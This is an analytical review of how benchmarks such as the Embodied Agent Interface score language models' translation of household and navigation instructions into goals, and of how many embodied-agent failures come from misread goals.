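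The fourth step changes when the instruction doesn't specify which objects to use. For "make a tower of height 3", any three blocks will do. The algorithm compares the two initial states with each other and the two goals with each other, without requiring a block to have the same match in both comparisons. This solves the same problem as BEHAVIOR's goal options without listing thousands of options. Zuo and colleagues prove that the method is correct in both cases, and it took an average of 12 milliseconds per problem on a laptop.

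The third step is difficult because Zuo and colleagues had to work out by hand, separately for each domain, which facts follow from which. That is manageable for blocks on a table, but for a kitchen someone would have to write rules for doors, taps, hands, rags and everything else the simulator records. Planetarium also covers only the simplest part of PDDL, in which a goal is a list of facts that must be true. This excludes "or", "not", quantifiers and ordering, all of which appear in the Embodied Agent Interface's reference goals.

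Li and colleagues score preconditions and effects with a method that falls between comparing lists and proving equivalence. Their program breaks each formula into parts, finds the best pairing between the parts of the two formulas, and repeats this inside nested parts, so reordering the parts does not lower the score. But their pseudocode returns zero when two expressions are of different types, so a statement about all plates would not match a list of statements about each plate.

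Applying the different checks to the dishwasher shows how they disagree:

| Model's goal | F1 | Exact match | Solvable | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soap missing | 0.889 | No | Yes | No |
| Complete, plus OPEN(dishwasher) | 0.909 | No | No | No |
| Complete, but with "not OPEN" in place of CLOSED | 0.800 | No | Yes | Yes |
| No conditions at all | 0.000 | No | Yes | No |

Only the third goal is correct, but it has the second-lowest F1 and fails the exact match. This is because VirtualHome has separate words for open and closed, and a plain comparison doesn't account for their being opposites. Benchmarks can avoid many such cases by telling the model exactly which words to use. That works well for simple goals, but the score then partly measures how well the model follows the wording instructions.

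### Scoring goals about time

For instructions about order, a list of conditions is not enough. "Visit the bank, then the store" and "visit the store, then the bank" mention the same two places. For Lang2LTL, the navigation system mentioned earlier, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments*, split the translation into three steps and tested each one. For "Go to the store on Main Street, but only after the bank", the system does the following:

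1. It picks out the phrases that refer to places, "the store on Main Street" and "the bank".
2. It matches each phrase to a landmark on the map, here a Walmart and a Chase bank, and replaces them with the letters A and B.
3. It translates "Go to A, but only after visiting B" into a formula: eventually A, and not A until B.

On 2,100 commands about 21 cities, the first step was right 98.01% of the time, the second 98.20%, and the whole system 81.83%. If the errors in the first two steps are independent, about 96% of commands get through both, so most of the loss must come from the third step. Wrong formulas also caused the failures when Liu and colleagues tried the system on a real robot. Scoring each step separately applies the idea of separating interpretation from planning within interpretation itself. A single accuracy for goal interpretation wouldn't show whether a model had picked the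 wrong shop or misunderstood "only after".

Formulas, like lists, can be written differently and still mean the same thing. "Always not A" and "not eventually A" both mean that the robot must never visit A, but a word-by-word comparison would mark one of them wrong. Programs already exist that check whether two temporal-logic formulas are equivalent, and they don't need hand-written rules about kitchens. Liu and colleagues used one to ensure that some of their test formulas were not equivalent to any training formula. A benchmark could use the same kind of program to grade a model's formulas.

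The robot trial also gives a reason not to score translations by whether the goal is solvable. Liu and colleagues report that the system correctly translated 52 commands, 12 of which were impossible to satisfy. For those 12, the planner found no solution and the robot stopped, as it should. A test that rewarded solvable goals would have marked all 12 translations as failures, and would have given a higher score to a model that silently changed the impossible commands into possible ones.

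### Asking a person or another model

People can judge things that none of these programs can. A person can recognize that a dishwasher is closed if it isn't open, or decide that washing the dishes doesn't require the soap to be in the machine at the end. But human checking, which T3 Planner used, is slow and needs people who can read the formulas. Judges may also disagree about instructions like "clean up the kitchen", where the right goal depends on whose kitchen it is.

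A language model could judge faster, but it might share the mistakes of the model it judges. According to Li and colleagues, all the language models they tested put the chicken directly on the table when asked to serve a meal. A judge prone to the same mistake could approve ontop(chicken, table). Before trusting such a judge, researchers would need to test it on goals they already know to be wrong, including ones that sound right in conversation, and count how many it approves.

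## What do language models get wrong when they interpret goals?

When Li and colleagues tested 18 language models in 2024, the models wrote much better goals for BEHAVIOR than for VirtualHome. The best F1 score was 82.7% in BEHAVIOR (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) but only 42.7% in VirtualHome (o1-preview). The lowest scores were 28.3% in BEHAVIOR (Llama 3 8B) and 22.4% in VirtualHome (Command R+). These models are now old, so their scores are a historical baseline. Li and colleagues also broke the scores down by type of condition, which shows what kinds of mistakes the models made.

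Seventeen of the 18 models did better in BEHAVIOR than in VirtualHome. The exception, Cohere's Command R, scored 36.7% in VirtualHome, the second-best result there, and 36.0% in BEHAVIOR, the second-worst. If both scores measured a single ability to interpret instructions, the two rankings should not differ this much.

### Long goals for short tasks

The table gives precision and then recall, in percent, for four of the stronger models. BEHAVIOR has no action conditions.

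| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome states | 25.3 / 60.9 | 47.2 / 47.5 | 29.0 / 60.0 | 28.2 / 60.3 |
| VirtualHome relations | 31.1 / 63.8 | 42.0 / 7.2 | 31.5 / 43.6 | 44.9 / 62.4 |
| VirtualHome actions | 14.0 / 98.8 | 24.1 / 81.4 | 20.5 / 85.8 | 26.0 / 81.5 |
| **VirtualHome F1** | 33.0 | 36.2 | 36.5 | 42.7 |
| BEHAVIOR states | 74.0 / 94.8 | 94.0 / 92.8 | 67.1 / 94.8 | 66.8 / 94.8 |
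| BEHAVIOR relations | 84.4 / 81.3 | 74.4 / 76.7 | 81.1 / 78.5 | 82.9 / 82.7 |
| **BEHAVIOR F1** | 82.7 | 79.6 | 79.2 | 81.6 |

VirtualHome's reference goals contain 162 required actions, such as touching the cat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found 160 of them (98.8% recall), but its precision was 14.0%, so it must have listed about 1,140 actions, most of them not required. By the same arithmetic, o1-preview listed about 510 actions and found 132 of the required ones. It missed more required actions than Claude, but its F1 for actions was much higher (39.5% against 24.5%) because a larger share of the actions it listed were correct.

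The same calculation works for all types of condition together. It gives the average number of conditions that each model wrote per instruction:

| | Reference goals | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome | 2.4 | 7.6 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| BEHAVIOR | 6.7 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 7.4 |

In BEHAVIOR, all four models wrote goals of about the right length. The reference goals in VirtualHome are only about a third as long as those in BEHAVIOR, but Claude wrote goals of the same length in both. GPT-4o and o1-preview wrote somewhat shorter goals in VirtualHome, but still included twice as many conditions as the reference goals.

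Wrong conditions account for most of Claude's low VirtualHome score. If Claude had left them out and kept the correct ones, its F1 would have been about 82%, almost the same as in BEHAVIOR. If it had instead added every condition it missed but kept the wrong ones, its F1 would have been only about 44%. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between the simulators to VirtualHome's larger space of possible states. That may contribute, but difficulty searching a large space could just as well lead a model to write too few conditions as too many.

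Models also have lower recall in VirtualHome than in BEHAVIOR, which over-generation doesn't explain. Claude, GPT-4o and o1-preview each found 95% of the states in BEHAVIOR but about 60% in VirtualHome, where Llama 3 70B and o1-mini also came within two points of 60%. Five such different models are unlikely to miss the same share of conditions by chance. More likely, they missed many of the same ones, possibly because the instructions don't imply them.

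Gemini 1.5 Pro, by contrast, left out most relations in VirtualHome. It wrote only about 50 for all 338 instructions and found 7.2% of the relations in the reference goals. It was able to write relations, since it found 76.7% of them in BEHAVIOR. It may have interpreted the VirtualHome prompt as a request mainly for states and actions. Its overall F1 of 36.2% is almost the same as GPT-4o's and does not show this omission.

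### Steps that end up in the goal

Li and colleagues found two common errors in both commercial and open models. One is listing intermediate conditions as final ones. For the VirtualHome task "Drink", GPT-4o included open(freezer) and inside(water, glass) in the goal. The freezer condition is the same kind of mistake as the open refrigerator in the meal example. The glass condition is stranger because, in a real kitchen, water that is still in the glass at the end has not been drunk.

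This error should lower precision for states, and in BEHAVIOR it does. The reference goals there contain 153 states. GPT-4o wrote about 216, missing only eight of the reference states but adding about 71 that did not belong. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a precision of 94.0%, added about nine, so even in 2024 a model could avoid most of these mistakes in at least one simulator.

The surplus of actions in VirtualHome probably comes from the same error. A model that lists the steps an agent would take along the way, such as walking to the kitchen or picking up a glass, will produce a total similar to Claude's 1,140 actions.

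### Relations that people leave unsaid

The other common error is leaving out relations that people rarely mention. Li and colleagues' main example is the chicken that GPT-4o put directly on the table. In the main text they attribute this mistake to all the models they tested, but in the appendix to GPT-4o and "many other models", so it is unclear exactly how many models made it.

For "cleaning sneakers", every model reportedly left out onfloor(gym_shoe, floor), the condition that the shoes end up on the floor. This is a less convincing example of a mistake than putting chicken on a bare table, which makes a mess. Someone who cleans a pair of sneakers and leaves them on a shelf has arguably done the job.

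In BEHAVIOR, all four models found a larger share of the states than of the relations, which fits the general pattern that relations are harder to find. In VirtualHome, the pattern depends on the model, and Claude and o1-preview found a slightly larger share of the relations than of the states.

In the chicken example, GPT-4o replaced the relation involving the plate with a different one, so "leaving out" is also slightly misleading. Across BEHAVIOR, it missed about 112 relations and wrote about 95 wrong ones. The totals don't show which wrong relation belongs to which missing one, but they are what you would expect if the model often replaced one relation with another.

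Format errors explain little of the stronger models' errors in interpreting goals. Li and colleagues found that commercial models such as GPT and Claude almost never broke the required format when they had a clear prompt with examples, while open models such as Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 8x22B occasionally did.

### Three explanations and no experiments

Li and colleagues suggest three causes:

- **Word-by-word translation.** The model turns the words of the instruction directly into symbols without checking them against the scene. "Put the chicken on the table" becomes ontop(chicken, table).
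- **Reasoning that leaks into the answer.** Models often answer questions better when they write out intermediate steps first. The prompt forbids any explanation, so the model may put its steps into the only place available, the list of goal conditions.
- **Reporting bias.** People leave obvious facts out of what they write. A model that learned from their writing has read about many meals on tables and relatively few plates under them.

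All three explanations are plausible, but Li and colleagues offer them as interpretations and don't test any of them experimentally in their analysis of goal interpretation. Each also covers only some of the errors. Reporting bias fits the missing plate but not the open freezer, because people rarely mention opening a freezer either. Word-by-word translation doesn't obviously fit the freezer unless the task's description narrates the steps, in which case a model that translated every clause would put the steps into the goal.

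The study contains indirect evidence against the explanation that models add unnecessary conditions mainly because they have no other space for their reasoning. The two o1 models reason privately before they answer, so if this explanation were right, they should add far fewer unnecessary conditions than the other models. In BEHAVIOR, however, their precision for states was 63.8% (o1-mini) and 66.8% (o1-preview), no better than GPT-4o's 67.1%. In VirtualHome, o1-mini wrote about 5.4 conditions per instruction and GPT-4o about 5.3. This evidence is weak because the models differ in many other ways.

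Better tests would be easy to run. Researchers could test for leaking reasoning by giving one model the same instructions with and without room to think, then counting the intermediate conditions in its goals. They could test for word-by-word translation by removing the plates from the scene. Chicken on the table would then be a reasonable goal, so a model that took the scene into account would write different goals for the two versions. They could test for reporting bias by mentioning the plate in the instruction and checking whether the error goes away.

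### Letting the model vote

Another way to learn about an error is to ask the same model several times. Xu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Structured Self-Consistency*, tried this to improve scores on the 338 VirtualHome instructions, using two small open models of about 7 billion parameters, openPangu-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers the same prompt five times, with some randomness so that the answers can differ.
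2. A program discards answers that break the format or use words the simulator doesn't have.
3. It converts the remaining answers to a standard form, so that two goals with the same conditions in a different order count as the same goal.
4. It returns the goal that occurs most often.

Suppose a model gives five answers to the dishwasher instruction. Two contain the five correct conditions in different orders, one leaves out the soap, one adds OPEN(dishwasher), and one lacks a closing bracket. The program discards the answer with the missing bracket, and the correct goal wins with two votes, against one for each of the other two goals.

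The vote is between whole goals, so it works best when goals are short. If a long goal comes out slightly differently each time, all five answers get one vote and there is no majority. Voting also can't correct a mistake that the model makes in all five answers, such as putting the chicken on the table.

The F1 scores, in percent, were:

| | openPangu-7B | openPangu-7B with voting | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B with voting |
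|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 21.36 | 34.29 | 24.20 | 26.49 |
| States | 30.58 | 38.09 | 36.38 | 35.76 |
| Relations | 14.53 | 25.68 | 22.32 | 19.48 |
| Actions | 16.09 | 36.71 | 16.01 | 21.21 |

OpenPangu improved on every type of condition. Qwen improved only on actions and got slightly worse on states and relations, although Xu and colleagues describe consistent improvements on all three.

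Their main table also probably swaps precision and recall in three of its four sets of results. This would explain why they report that Qwen's recall more than tripled while its precision fell by almost two thirds, which their own breakdown by condition type contradicts. With the labels corrected, Qwen's precision rose only from 16.1% to 17.9% and its recall from 49.2% to 51.3%. OpenPangu's precision rose from 16.6% to 25.1% and its recall from 30.1% to 53.9%. The swap doesn't affect F1.

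It is also unclear how much of openPangu's gain came from voting. Xu and colleagues say that their method leaves the prompts unchanged, but elsewhere they credit the gains to both structured prompts and voting. I suspect the prompt mattered because openPangu's recall for actions rose from 46.7% to 99.4%. Discarding broken answers might explain part of that jump, but it is hard to see how a vote among a model's own answers could take it from finding about half the required actions to nearly all of them. Even then, its precision for actions was only 22.5%, so it still listed more than four actions for every one in the reference goals.

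Whatever the cause, openPangu, a 7-billion-parameter model, got a higher VirtualHome score than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had in 2024. The result is better evidence of the score's limits than of the model's ability, and it would be a weak reason to choose openPangu for a robot that must understand new kinds of instructions.

### What the 2025 challenge teams found

The benchmark's creators ran a public competition on it at NeurIPS 2025. As Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, 58 teams took part and made more than 4,500 submissions. The organizers also ran Gemini 2.5 Pro without any special preparation, for comparison. The goal-interpretation scores, as F1 in percent, were:

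| | VirtualHome | BEHAVIOR |
|---|---|---|
| AxisTilted2 (first place) | 65.4 | 99.6 |
| SingaX (second place) | 64.5 | 86.2 |
| CtrlAct (third place) | 48.2 | 83.2 |
| nju-lamda12 (most innovative approach) | 57.9 | 85.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, unprepared | 37.8 | 85.4 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's VirtualHome score is very close to the 36.2% that Gemini 1.5 Pro got in 2024. The test sets differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they give no sign that the newer and generally much stronger model had solved the problem. The competing teams did far better in VirtualHome, mainly by teaching their systems the benchmark's requirements.

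AxisTilted2 did this most directly. The team asked a stronger model, such as GPT-5-mini, for an answer and ran the benchmark's own scoring program on it. If the program found errors, they added the error report to the prompt and asked again, up to eight times. They then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. The team's slides, *Evaluator-Guided LLM Distillation for Embodied Agent Decision-Making* (Pradeep and Sreekala, 2025), list Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. For VirtualHome, the team also trained a model to imitate the scoring program, so it could judge and correct answers to new tasks that had no reference.

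Without training any models, the SingaX team gave GPT-5 the error reports from earlier attempts, had it write general rules, and added those rules to the prompt. They then collected answers from Qwen, Gemini and GPT models, and another language model picked the best one. Using several kinds of model addresses a weakness of Xu and colleagues' method, since a mistake that one model always makes may not occur in the others. It wouldn't correct a mistake that every model makes, which could include putting the chicken on the table.

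CtrlAct concluded that many goal-interpretation errors came from ambiguous language, not poor spatial reasoning. The team wrote prompt rules that, for example, distinguish verbs that imply a finished result from verbs that only describe an activity. Under these rules, "wash clothes" need not require that the clothes be clean, depending on where the task ends. A model that adds CLEAN(clothes) may then lose precision, even though most people would consider clean clothes the whole point of washing. Such errors may come more from the benchmark's conventions than from a misunderstanding.

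Bao and colleagues see a "human-simulator mismatch" across the top submissions. In their view, leading models have enough general knowledge, but they don't follow the simulator's exact rules and they omit what people usually leave unsaid. The SingaX result fits this view well, because adding rules to a prompt can give a model the benchmark's requirements but can't teach it much about kitchens. The mismatch fits planning errors better than goal-interpretation errors. Bao and colleagues' example, "put the milk in the fridge", leaves out steps such as opening the door, and a planner that copies this phrasing will leave them out too. In goal interpretation, the typical error is the reverse, with the model including the open door in the goal.

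It is also unclear how new the final test was. Bao and colleagues describe a hidden set of 4,745 instructions, including six newly annotated scenarios. But their counts of its states, relations, actions and plan steps are each exactly four times those for the original 338 VirtualHome instructions. They also give an average plan length of 8.76 steps, the same as in the original data, although 11,840 steps over 4,745 plans would average 2.5. All the success rates they report for BEHAVIOR are whole percentages, as they would be if that half of the test had 100 tasks, like the public version. This doesn't prove that the teams had seen the test tasks before, but I would want to see the hidden set before treating AxisTilted2's 99.6% as evidence that a model can interpret unfamiliar instructions almost perfectly.

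Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to be the newest leading commercial model with a published score of its own for this task. Lei and Liang also tested DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2026, on a smaller set of 68 instructions. A new round of the competition, which uses only VirtualHome, was due to have its final evaluation in June 2026. The leaderboard on Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026* (2026) was still empty in April, and no results seem to have been published since. We therefore don't know how well the leading models of late 2026 interpret these instructions.

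## How many task failures come from misread goals?

Li and colleagues ran the pipeline test with 15 language models on the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks and reported it in an appendix to their 2024 paper. For both action sequencing and subgoal decomposition, each model planned once for the reference goal and once for the goal it had written itself.

All 15 models did worse at action sequencing with their own goals than with the reference goals, but their mean success rate fell only 5.6 points, from 32.1% to 26.5%. The table shows success rates in percent for six of the models, with the reference goal first in each pair and the model's own goal second.

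| | Goal interpretation F1 | Action sequencing: task success | Action sequencing: execution success | Subgoal decomposition: task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 47 → 42 | 53 → 55 | 48 → 38 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 77.2 | 38 → 32 | 45 → 47 | 37 → 37 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 77.0 | 51 → 46 | 59 → 54 | 39 → 35 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.9 | 34 → 26 | 42 → 40 | 20 → 19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50.4 | 16 → 14 | 20 → 32 | 24 → 14 |
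| Llama 3 8B | 28.3 | 10 → 0 | 16 → 5 | 21 → 3 |
| **Mean of all 15** | 62.4 | 32.1 → 26.5 | 40.4 → 37.7 | 29.3 → 22.6 |

### Plans for the wrong goal often run

Most failures remained when these models were given the right goal, so bad planning was enough to explain most failures. On average, the models failed 68 of the 100 action-sequencing tasks with the reference goals and 74 with goals they had inferred themselves. GPT-4o's most common planning error, leaving out a necessary step, stopped 36 of its plans with the reference goals and 35 with its own.

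Execution success changed by five points or less for ten of the 15 models, and it rose for five of the 15. For example, slightly more of GPT-4o's plans ran to the end when it used its own goals, but fewer achieved the task. The number of plans that ran to the end but missed the goal rose from 6 to 13.

Li and colleagues explain this by pointing out that a plan runs if the model understands the environment and its vocabulary, which are the same in both versions. Checking only whether the actions worked would therefore usually miss a misread goal.

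The weakest models behaved differently. When Cohere's Command R used its own goals, 38 of its plans included nonexistent objects or actions, up from 13, and its success rate fell from 16% to 5%. Llama 3 8B made this error in 25 plans, up from 15. Both models may have copied invalid names from their goals into their plans. If so, part of their drop in performance comes from not sticking to the simulator's vocabulary rather than from misunderstanding what the person wanted.

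The numbers are also imprecise. Li and colleagues report one value per model and version, without error bars. For 11 of the 15 models, the subgoal-decomposition score for the same test is one or two points higher in the main overview than in the appendix.

GPT-4o's loss of five tasks could also be due to chance. If the choice of goal made no difference and five tasks changed outcome by chance, all five would change in the same direction about one time in 16. The pattern across models is much stronger evidence than any single model's result, because all 15 models lost tasks in action sequencing and 14 did in subgoal decomposition, where GPT-4 Turbo stayed level.

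### Between 5 and 58 misread goals

GPT-4o may have misread more than five instructions. A misread goal can turn success into failure only on a task the model is able to plan, and GPT-4o failed 53 of the 100 tasks even with the right goal.

Suppose for now that GPT-4o solved no task with its own goal that it had failed with the reference goal. The action-sequencing tasks then divide as follows:

- It solved 42 tasks with either goal.
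- It solved 5 tasks only with the reference goal.
- It failed 53 tasks with either goal.

A misreading is harmful here if the agent would fail the task even with a perfect plan for the goal it wrote. None of the 42 tasks involved a harmful misreading, because GPT-4o planned for its own goal and still met the reference goal. Leaving chance aside, all 5 lost tasks involved one. Any number of the other 53 could also have involved one, because a robot that never opens the refrigerator fails whether its goal was to put the chicken on a plate or on the bare table. So GPT-4o harmfully misread between 5 and 58 of the 100 instructions.

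Dropping the assumption doesn't narrow this range much. A model might gain a few tasks by luck, or because its own goal was easier to plan for. If GPT-4o gained three tasks, it must have lost eight to end up five behind, so the lower bound would be 8. The upper bound would still be 58, the number of tasks it failed with its own goals.

For Llama 3 8B, the same reasoning gives a range of 10 to 100, because the model solved ten tasks with the reference goals and none with its own. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost two points, fewer than GPT-4o, although its F1 for goal interpretation was almost 30 points lower. Ranking models by this loss would put GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead of GPT-4o at understanding instructions, mainly because it planned so badly that it had few successes to lose.

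A better planner would expose more of the misreadings. Suppose a model harmfully misreads 20 of 100 instructions, spread evenly over easy and hard tasks:

| Success rate with the reference goal | Success rate with the model's own goal | Measured loss, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 2 |
| 47% | 37.6% | 9.4 |
| 81% | 64.8% | 16.2 |
| 100% | 80% | 20 |

The model harmfully misreads the same share of instructions, *m*, in every row. If *p* is the success rate with the reference goal, the loss is *p* × *m*.

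We can roughly estimate *m* by working backwards. GPT-4o lost 5 of the 47 tasks it could plan, which suggests about 11 harmful misreadings per 100 tasks. In subgoal decomposition it lost 10 of 48, which suggests about 21. The estimate is not very reliable, because it roughly doubles when the planning format changes, even though the instructions, and probably the written goals, were the same.

Both estimates may also be too low because they assume that GPT-4o misreads easy and hard tasks equally often. Li and colleagues found that its success rate in action sequencing fell as the number of goal conditions rose, so the tasks it failed probably had longer goals on average. A longer goal gives the model more chances to misread part of it.

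The comparison leaves out the three best planners in the study, whose results would be the most informative. With the reference goals, o1-preview completed 81% of the action-sequencing tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 60% and o1-mini 56%, but the appendix has no pipeline results for any of them. For o1-preview, only 19 tasks would fail with either goal, so the range between the bounds would be at most 19 tasks wide instead of 53.

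Letting an agent retry failed plans would also improve its planning, but in a pipeline test the error messages could give away the reference goal. When Li and colleagues let GPT-4o replan, for example, the message listed the goal conditions that its plan had not satisfied.

A more direct experiment would remove the model from the planning step. Someone could give the 100 goals that GPT-4o wrote and the expert action definitions to the classical planner from the transition-modeling test, then check the resulting plans against the reference goals. The number of failures would be a much better estimate than "between 5 and 58", although the planner might time out on some tasks and satisfy an omitted condition by luck on others.

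### Why so many missing conditions cost so few tasks

GPT-4o's losses look surprisingly small next to its goal-interpretation scores. Its recall on BEHAVIOR was 82.2%, so it left out almost one in five of the reference conditions, and the average goal has 6.7 conditions. If it found each condition independently with a probability of 0.822, the chance of finding all of them would be:

0.822^6.7 ≈ 0.27

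About 27% of its goals would then be complete. Its actual success rate in the pipeline test was 42%. The rate would have been about 13% (0.27 × 47%) if every incomplete goal had led to failure and complete goals had been no easier or harder to plan for than others.

That is a big discrepancy. A drop from 47% to 42% implies that about 89% of the goals were good enough for the tasks the model could plan. If errors were independent, this would require a recall of about 98%.

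Variation in goal length explains a small part of the gap. If half the tasks had 3 conditions and half had 10.4, which keeps the average at 6.7, the share of complete goals would be about 34% instead of 27%. The tasks a model can plan also tend to have shorter goals, which explains some of the gap. But even if all 47 of GPT-4o's plannable tasks had only three conditions, independent errors would leave about 26 successes.

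Clustered errors can explain much more. BEHAVIOR goals often repeat the same relation for several objects, such as one apple in each of seven jars. If a model writes `ontop` where the reference goal has `inside`, that one mistake makes it miss all seven conditions. GPT-4o missed about 120 conditions in total. If it had missed every condition in some goals of average length and none in the others, only about 18 goals would have been wrong. With the other 82 goals complete and the same planning ability, the pipeline success rate would be about 39%, close to the observed 42%.

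The errors are unlikely to cluster completely, though, because some known errors affect only part of a goal. Many of the missing conditions probably did no harm, because they were already true at the start and the agent didn't change them.

In subgoal decomposition, the models may also have had a second chance to work out what the instruction meant, because Li and colleagues' prompt for this step gives the name of the task as well as the goal. A model that sees "bottling fruit" above an incomplete list of conditions might still put all the fruit in the bottles. If the pipeline version kept the task name, some plans could have matched the instruction more closely than the goals they were meant to achieve.

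If the errors were clustered, GPT-4o misread fewer instructions than its F1 suggests. If the omissions were harmless, it misread many instructions without lowering its success rate. The exact-match score would help distinguish these cases, because clustering would raise it and harmless omissions would not.

This calculation uses only recall, so it leaves out the wrong conditions that GPT-4o added. Some of those would make a task impossible or send an object to the wrong place, so the 42% success rate is even harder to explain if errors are independent.

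### Labelling failures after the run

Another way to count misread goals is to let an agent work from the original instruction, collect the runs that fail, and decide what went wrong in each one. This method also works for agents that never write down a goal.

In *EmbodiedBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) assigned the errors in 110 failed GPT-4o runs to stages of the model's planning process. They took the runs from two of their four environments, choosing ten from each group of tasks. Their agents receive camera images as well as an instruction. At each planning step, the model describes what it sees, reflects on its earlier actions, reasons about the task and writes a plan.

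In EB-ALFRED, which covers household tasks, 55% of the errors were in planning, 41% in reasoning and 4% in perception. In EB-Manipulation, where the model controls a robot arm, 44% were in planning and 33% in perception.

None of these figures covers misread instructions, because there was no label for them. The 11 specific errors on the list include seeing objects that aren't there, leaving out steps and stopping too early. If an agent put the chicken on the bare table, never touched the plate and declared itself finished, a reviewer could reasonably choose "missing steps" or "wrong termination decision". Those two labels account for 36% of the errors in EB-ALFRED. Some of these errors may be misread goals, but the published percentages don't show how many.

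Other studies have the same gap. *EmbodiedEval* (2025) sorts failures into four groups: misperceiving the scene, exploring too little, reasoning badly about space, and planning badly. It counts misinterpreting a phrase like "to my left" as bad spatial reasoning, which puts a misread instruction in the same group as a failure to walk around a sofa. This grouping makes sense if the aim is to improve spatial reasoning, but it doesn't separate misread goals from other failures.

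*Robobench* (2025) comes closer to answering the question, concluding that most planning failures come from trouble turning reasoning into executable actions, not from misunderstood instructions. This agrees with Li and colleagues' test, in which many failures remained when the models had the right goal. However, 24% of the errors in *Robobench* are "identification errors", in which a model confuses objects or gives an action the wrong parameters. A model that picks up the wrong box may have misperceived the boxes or misunderstood which one the person meant. The conclusion therefore depends partly on how the labellers separated misunderstood instructions from other errors.

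Yang and colleagues' benchmark also offers some evidence that doesn't depend on labels. It includes groups of tasks with plain instructions, instructions with extra context, and instructions that describe objects indirectly. One plain instruction is to put washed lettuce in the refrigerator. The indirect version asks for a "washed leafy green vegetable" to go in a receptacle that can keep it fresh for several days. GPT-4o's success rates, in percent, were:

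| | Plain | Extra context | Indirect description |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-ALFRED | 64 | 68 | 54 |
| EB-Habitat | 86 | 56 | 44 |

If the tasks differed only in wording, a drop in success would come from misreading the instructions. The lettuce example fits this design, but others do not. In EB-Habitat, one instruction with extra context tells the agent to move a bowl to the sofa if the fridge door is open and a hammer otherwise. The agent has to find and check the door as well as understand the sentence, so GPT-4o's 30-point drop isn't due only to misreading. Each group in these two environments has only 50 tasks, so the four-point difference in EB-ALFRED amounts to two tasks. Even a comparison of perfectly matched tasks would miss a mistake that the model makes with both wordings, such as leaving out the plate.

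### One cause per failure

More recent studies have clearer rules for choosing a label. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, examined a robot system that succeeded in 19 of 100 simulated household runs. They attributed each of the 81 failures to the earliest error that the robot never recovered from and that prevented it from completing the task. For example, if the robot fails to grasp a cup and later tries to place it on the shelf, the failed grasp counts as the cause.

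They attributed 17 failures to task planning, 21 to navigation and positioning, and 43 to handling objects. Three reviewers gave the same label to 26 of 30 sampled failures, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement doesn't solve masking, however. An agent misreads an instruction before it moves, but an observer may not notice until the end, when the chicken arrives in the wrong place. If the gripper drops the chicken on the way, the observer sees a handling error and never learns where the robot meant to put it. Labels of this kind miss misread goals for the same reason the pipeline test does.

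Wang and colleagues saw this kind of masking when they improved their system. Adding a library of demonstrations, a visual memory and two ways of correcting the robot's position together raised success on the same runs from 19% to 47%. As planning and navigation errors became rarer, more runs reached the later stages, and handling errors made up most of the remaining failures. The researchers call this a "moving failure frontier". A breakdown of failures describes one system at one point in its development, and the shares can change a lot once somebody fixes the most common fault.

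Wang and colleagues group choosing the wrong object, or the wrong place to put something, with planning errors, but some of these failures may be misread goals. The original system had nine of them and the improved system had none. The demonstration library gives the planner a card that states the task's goal, how to tell when the task is complete, and the order of the steps. Since stating the goal is a good way to correct a misreading, the card might have fixed the model's understanding of the goal, its planning, or both. Testing a card with only the goal on it would help to separate them.

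Automatic labels can be more misleading. *GG-Nav* (2026), a study of robots that navigate to a described object, uses a fixed series of checks to label the cause of each failure. The cause is exploration if the correct object never entered the camera's view, and grounding if it did but the model never identified it as the target. The remaining labels cover losing track of the object, not reaching it and stopping in the wrong place. If a person asks for the chair by the window and the robot looks for one by the door, the checks will attribute the failure to exploration or grounding, depending on whether the right chair came into view.

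*EmbodiedLab* (2026), which tests agents on laboratory experiments, also assigns each failed run to its first decisive error, meaning the earliest one that would have caused the failure by itself. Because each run gets only one label, the percentages add up to 100%, but they don't measure how often each error occurs. If a robot misreads 20 goals and also drops the object in 15 of those runs, a reviewer who can see the misreading should count 20 misread goals, while one who can see only the movements may count five.

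*WorldFailBench* (2026) is more explicit about this limit, cautioning that its failure labels describe observable behavior and do not establish the internal cause. It separates planning failures from execution failures and has a third label for cases that nobody can judge reliably. Choosing the wrong target counts as a planning failure whether the agent misunderstood the request or understood it and lost track of the task.

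### Can language models do the labelling?

Wang and colleagues had a language model diagnose each failure three times before human reviewers made the final decision.

The best evidence here on how reliable such judges are comes from software agents, which search the web, write code or analyze data without a physical or simulated body. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the judging of an agent's goal, plan and action (GPA) among several language models. One judge decides whether the result satisfies the user's goal, others assess the quality of the plan and whether the agent followed it, and the rest assess tool use, consistency and efficiency.

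The judges were tested on 59 records of a web-research system in which people had marked 281 errors. Together, the judges identified 267 (95%) and correctly located 241 (86%). A single general-purpose judge found at most 154 (55%). This suggests that asking several narrow questions works better than asking one model to find every error.

The judges' 95% figure is recall, so it doesn't count false alarms. Their scores agreed with human scores only 73.1% of the time. When the judges scored the same records again, their consistency averaged 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The judge of plan quality was the least consistent, at 0.628, although automatically rewriting its prompt raised this to 0.814.

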